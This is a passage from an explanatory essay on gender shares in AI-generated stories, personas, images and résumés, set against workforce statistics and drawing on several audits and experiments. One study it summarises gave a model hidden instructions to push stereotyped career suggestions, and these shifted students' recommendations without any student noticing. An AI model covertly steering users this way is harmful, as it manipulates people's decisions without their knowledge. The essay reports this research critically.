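Suppose a company does publish such figures, and they show that 80 percent of the journalists in its model's stories are women, compared with 41.1 percent in the American workforce. Someone still has to decide whether this gap is a fault. The usual argument that it is has four steps:

1. The text conveys who does the job.
2. Readers' beliefs about the job shift accordingly.
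3. Those beliefs should match the workforce.
4. So the text should match the workforce too.

The same argument applies to the German Wikipedia article that names 41 men and 18 women, but the argument's steps hold better for some kinds of text than for others.

### What different texts convey

The case for treating a difference from the workforce as a fault is strongest for factual answers. If a chatbot says that 80 percent of American journalists are women, it is wrong, whether or not anyone believes it. An auditor can also check vaguer answers, such as "most engineers are men", against workforce statistics.

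An encyclopedia article conveys who does a job less directly. Its pictures come fairly close to showing this directly, because an editor can illustrate nursing with a photograph of almost any nurse. But people are mostly named because they are famous, so a reader who notices that 41 of the 59 people named in an article on journalism are men may or may not draw a conclusion about ordinary journalists. A difference from the workforce is therefore easier to call a fault in the pictures than in the names.

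A short story about a journalist named Maria doesn't convey that most journalists are women, just as a novel about a female detective doesn't describe the police in general. Only a collection of stories can match a share of 41.1 percent, and most users never see such a collection. But if a teacher generates 30 stories about different workers for a class, a pattern in them could convey something to the teacher and pupils about who does which job.

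Personas are invented people who stand in for real ones, for example when a company tests a product idea before asking customers. When a set of personas is meant to represent a population, its makeup is an implicit claim about that population. In the audit by van der Linden and colleagues, women made up 85 percent of the software developers in Gemini's output but 20 percent of those in the workforce. Suppose 80 percent of male developers and 50 percent of female developers like a new tool. About 74 percent of developers in the real workforce would like it, but a survey of Gemini's developers would give a figure of about 55 percent.

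In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, most of the profiles were of one gender and most of the workers were of the other. In 20 of these cases, the workers were mostly men and the profiles mostly women. Unless the user has asked for a balanced set, a gap of this kind in personas is a fault for the same reason that a wrong answer to a factual question is.

### How much pictures change beliefs

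For articles and stories, the argument depends more on what readers come to believe. The most direct evidence comes from image searches. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of 96 jobs in July 2013. They kept the 45 jobs for which paid workers could label gender reliably and compared the pictures with American workforce figures. For a job that women and men share equally, their fitted curve gives about 44 percent women in the pictures, which they round to 45. They also found some evidence that the pictures exaggerate stereotypes, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

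In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Americans to estimate the percentage of women in various jobs. Two weeks later, the participants saw a set of eight pictures for a job, chose one for an imaginary business presentation and estimated the percentage again. The researchers varied how many of the pictures showed women, from none to all eight. To disguise the purpose, they also asked about the job's prestige, growth and typical education.

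With all shares written as numbers between 0 and 1, the result was

later estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the pictures.

Replacing eight men with eight women raised the later estimate by 7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 12. Singh and colleagues found an average gap of 24 points in Wikipedia's pictures, and a gap of that size would change the estimate by less than 2 points.

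That is a small effect, but it came from a single look at eight pictures. Kay and colleagues cite cultivation theory, which came from television research and holds that long exposure to media gradually shapes people's beliefs about the world. If that is right, years of searches could have a larger effect. The experiment cannot confirm this, because participants gave their second estimate immediately after seeing the pictures.

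The experiment in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* tested beliefs about workers' ages. A nationally representative sample of 459 Americans searched Google for 22 occupations each. One group looked for pictures of people in those jobs, uploaded one picture per job and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group uploaded pictures of unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before estimating the same ages.

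People who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower than the control group's, and people who had uploaded a picture of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher. The paper also reports a difference of 5.46 years between uploads of women and uploads of men, which is hard to reconcile with those two figures.

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but the participants chose their own pictures. Someone who already thought of a job as young and female may have been more likely to pick a picture of a young woman. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the participants with people in the control group who already believed that mostly women did the job. People in the control group gave age estimates 2.15 years lower for jobs they considered female than for jobs they considered male. Searching for pictures widened this difference by 0.84 years.

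This supports the idea that pictures shape beliefs about workers, but doesn't show that they change beliefs about the share of women. On that question, Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* describes another study by Guilbeault, in which 45 minutes of exposure to online pictures made people more likely to associate certain jobs with one gender.

### What is known about text from models

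There seems to be no comparable experiment in which people estimate the share of women in a job before and after reading a language model's stories about it. The closest studies examine what people write with a model's help.

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 students write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the person's name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some used a Llama model with neutral instructions, and others used the same model with hidden instructions to suggest typically male jobs for men and typically female jobs for women.

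In 71 percent of their plans, students with the biased assistant recommended a job in which more than 60 percent of American workers had the same gender as the person in the biography. The figure was 45 percent for students without an assistant and 39 percent for those with the neutral one. Most of the change affected women. Students with the biased assistant recommended typically female jobs for 70 percent of the women, compared with 15 percent for students with the neutral one. None of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual.

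The experiment shows that a model can change which jobs people recommend for a woman without their noticing. The students' beliefs about the workforce may not have changed, though, since a student may have accepted a suggestion just to finish the task. The model was also deliberately biased, and an ordinary model that puts too many women in its stories might have a much weaker effect, or a different one.

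Model suggestions that go against stereotypes also have limited influence on writers. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), 414 people wrote short stories for an experiment, some of them with a tool that suggested the next word, as phone keyboards do. When every suggestion went against a stereotype, such as "she" for a doctor, people sometimes wrote more stories that broke with it. But they rejected these suggestions more often than stereotypical ones, and stories that broke with the stereotype were not the majority in any writing scenario. Baumler and Daumé add that it is unclear whether a model's influence on writers carries over to their readers.

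Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, found no sign that readers discount statements about gender when they know a machine produced them. Their Spanish-speaking participants judged biased statements taken from Google's autocomplete function and unbiased facts written by people. Telling participants that some of the material was AI-generated changed neither how much they agreed nor how quickly they answered. Agreeing with a statement is different from learning a proportion from stories, so a model's stories could plausibly affect beliefs about the workforce, but this is untested.

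### The case for accuracy

Accurate beliefs are useful to people who act on them. A student who wants to know whether she would be one of few women in an engineering firm needs the real share of engineers who are women. Accuracy also matters to anyone who wants that share to change, because a reader who thinks half of all engineers are already women has little reason to ask what keeps women out.

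Accuracy matters even more when a request concerns real groups in history. Van der Linden and colleagues cite pictures from Google's Gemini that showed people of colour as Nazi soldiers. Overrepresenting a group in such pictures gives a false account of who did what.

One objection is that people who know the real shares will use them to prejudge individuals. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, build on experiments by Cao and colleagues about a man and a woman who work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. People used what they knew about the two jobs to estimate who was the doctor, and they revised their estimates sensibly when they learned that one of the two had performed surgery. Yet people condemned someone else who reasoned the same way, often as sexist. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same inconsistency,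 more strongly than people did.

The hospital example shows why accurate beliefs about a group need not lead to unfair judgements of its members. Take the American figures of 43.8 percent women among physicians and 88.1 percent among nurses. If a doctor and a nurse chosen at random are of different genders, the odds that the man is the doctor are

(0.562 × 0.881) / (0.438 × 0.119) ≈ 9.5 to 1.

The woman therefore has about a 10 percent probability of being the doctor, mainly because so few nurses are men. If doctors are 100 times as likely as nurses to have performed surgery, and the woman has performed surgery, her odds of being the doctor rise to about 10.5 to 1, a probability of 91 percent. Ignoring the surgery would be unfair. Knowing the workforce figures is harmless as long as people give enough weight to what they know about the individual.

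### The case for an even split

The argument for accuracy is about who people think does a job now, while the argument for showing women and men equally is mostly about who they think could do it. Someone can know that 20 percent of software developers are women and also believe that a girl who likes programming could become a developer. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who don't see others like themselves in a profession are less likely to consider it attainable.

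The two aims conflict when one text affects both beliefs. A set of stories in which half of the developers are women might encourage some readers to consider the job but also mislead them about how many women do it. A chatbot can avoid much of this conflict by giving the real share of women when someone asks for it and varying the gender of the characters in its fiction. An encyclopedia can similarly state the share in its text and include pictures of both women and men.

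Kay and colleagues discuss three options for image search, which are showing an even split, matching the workforce, and keeping or exaggerating the stereotype, but they don't recommend any of them. They expect an even split to lower users' ratings at first, because people in their experiments preferred results with the same majority gender as the workforce. They suggest that people's expectations might change in the long run and the ratings might recover.

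The preference for stereotypical results is a practical problem for every proposal except exaggeration. If users rate stereotypical results more highly, a company that adjusts its search engine or language model to please them may increase exaggeration without intending to.

### The case for deliberate counter-examples

Other people want texts to work against the existing imbalance by showing many female engineers and male nurses. Van der Linden and colleagues cite supporting research in which role models who went against a stereotype increased people's motivation and confidence. However, Baumler and Daumé summarise earlier work as finding that such examples can briefly reduce implicit bias, but that the underlying attitudes are hard to change.

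Surprisingly, the goal of accurate beliefs can also justify counter-examples. Suppose that women hold 40 percent of the jobs in an occupation, that other media show 30 percent, and that readers' beliefs settle at the average of everything they see. If a fifth of what they see comes from a language model, the model share m that would give them an accurate belief satisfies

0.2m + 0.8 × 30 = 40,

so m is 80 percent. A model that matched the workforce would leave its readers believing that women hold 32 percent of the jobs.

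The fourth step of the argument therefore doesn't follow from the other three. Accurate beliefs require accurate text only if the rest of what people see is accurate too, or if the errors in it cancel out. The example is a poor guide to setting a model's share, though, because nobody knows how much of a reader's impression comes from chatbots. Readers' beliefs may also need less correction than in the example. Before seeing any pictures, participants in Kay and colleagues' study gave estimates that followed the real shares closely, with the workforce figures accounting for about 72 percent of the variation. The estimates could still all be a few points too low, even with such a close fit.

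### Why audit authors don't treat the workforce as a target

Matching the workforce may also make present inequality look natural. The share of women in a job reflects past discrimination, unequal access to training and expectations about who should do which work, as well as people's own preferences. A story about another male engineer leaves out these causes. If such stories influence who applies for engineering jobs, a model that matches today's figures could help preserve the inequality. A factual answer can avoid the problem by giving the share together with its history.

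Van der Linden and colleagues call the American labour figures a descriptive baseline and warn that matching them can make inequity seem natural. They also say that a departure from the figures doesn't establish harm alone. They consider the models' portrayal of many women in high-status professions ambiguous, since readers could see it as aspirational. Their example of a clear harm is that all four models portrayed almost every housekeeper as Hispanic. Gadhia and colleagues also use the labour figures only as a reference point.

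Even someone who wants an even split or counter-examples still needs the workforce figures to know whether a model makes existing differences look larger or smaller. The table shows how someone holding each of the three positions would judge some invented results.

| Women in the workforce | Women in the outputs | Accuracy | Even split | Counter-examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | Too few women | Too few women | Wrong direction |
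| 20% | 40% | Too many women | Still too few women | Right direction |
| 20% | 85% | Too many women | Too many women | Right direction, but extreme |
| 88% | 70% | Too few women | Still too many women | Right direction |
| 88% | 97% | Too many women | Too many women | Wrong direction |

Exaggeration, which appears in the first and last rows, is wrong under all three positions. An auditor can therefore call it a fault without first deciding what a model should match, provided the text has some influence on readers. The lean towards women that several audits have found is harder to judge. It brings some mostly male jobs closer to an even split, but it makes the imbalance in mostly female jobs worse by every standard.

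In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations. In most occupations, the models wrote about women more often than men, and more often than American labour figures would suggest. But more occupations were also 90 to 100 percent female in the models' output than in the labour figures. The researchers warn that this could reinforce the stereotypes attached to those jobs.

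### What a matching share can hide

Kay and colleagues noticed that many of the women shown as construction workers in their search results were sexualised caricatures, which a count of women and men would not show. Across occupations, raters found pictures of each occupation's majority gender more professional, competent and trustworthy. Some of this difference may reflect the raters' own expectations, since they may find a man more convincing as a builder even when the photographs are equally good.

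Mickel and colleagues looked for such differences in text. They kept asking models for personas and biographies, without specifying gender, until they had at least 100 about women and 100 about men for each job and prompt. They left out jobs in which either gender made up less than 10 percent of the outputs. For each job, they identified the words that a model used significantly more often for one gender.

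Next, they compared these words with the ones that distinguished women from men when the prompt did state a gender. The comparison uses word embeddings, so words with similar meanings are a short distance apart. For a set of words C and a comparison set T, the distance is

CH(C, T) = the average, over the words in C, of the distance to the nearest word in T.

The score is CH(C, words for stated women) − CH(C, words for stated men). A negative score means the words in C are closer to those the model uses when explicitly asked for a woman. The score was negative for the women and positive for the men in every job and model the researchers could test. The difference was larger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5.

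The scores show that the differences are consistent, but they are a poor measure of how large the differences are. The scores include only words that already differ significantly by gender, and with enough text even small differences become statistically significant. The researchers removed pronouns, but other words that merely indicate gender, such as "woman", could still contribute to the scores.

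The words themselves are more informative. Groups of words related to empathy, yoga, passion, inspiration, diversity and advocacy were more common in texts about women, and a group that included "sports" and "basketball" was more common in texts about men. Most of these words are positive, and a single biography of an inspiring female engineer would hardly be objectionable, but Mickel and colleagues object to the pattern. If a model's texts regularly make women responsible for promoting diversity, for example, they imply that women should fix their employers' problem. The researchers conclude that increasing the number of women without changing the descriptions may spread more of the same stereotypes.

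A comparison with official figures that divide workers only into women and men also cannot show that non-binary workers are missing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 produced no non-binary workers in any occupation, and GPT-4o-mini produced none in 35 of the 63.

The share of women in an occupation also cannot show whether the women and men differ in age. Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. The prompts for 34,560 of them gave the applicant's name, and half of the names were female. An audit of gender shares in these résumés would find an even split in every occupation. Yet applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. The age gap also appeared when the model chose the gender. Like the one in online images, it has no basis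 in the census figures.

The researchers then asked the same model to rate the résumés from 1 to 100. It generally gave older applicants higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's. The difference was small, about 0.4 points per decade of age, but it could affect a ranking in which many applicants have almost the same score.

Models can hide a real inequality in pay. Van der Linden and colleagues compared women's and men's salaries in their generated profiles, using jobs for which a model had produced both. In the labour data, men earned more by a median of $7,592 a year across the occupations with suitable figures. In the profiles from three of the four models, the median difference was zero. Equal pay may be a reasonable choice for fictional characters, but personas meant to represent American workers would give a company a false picture of what its female customers earn.
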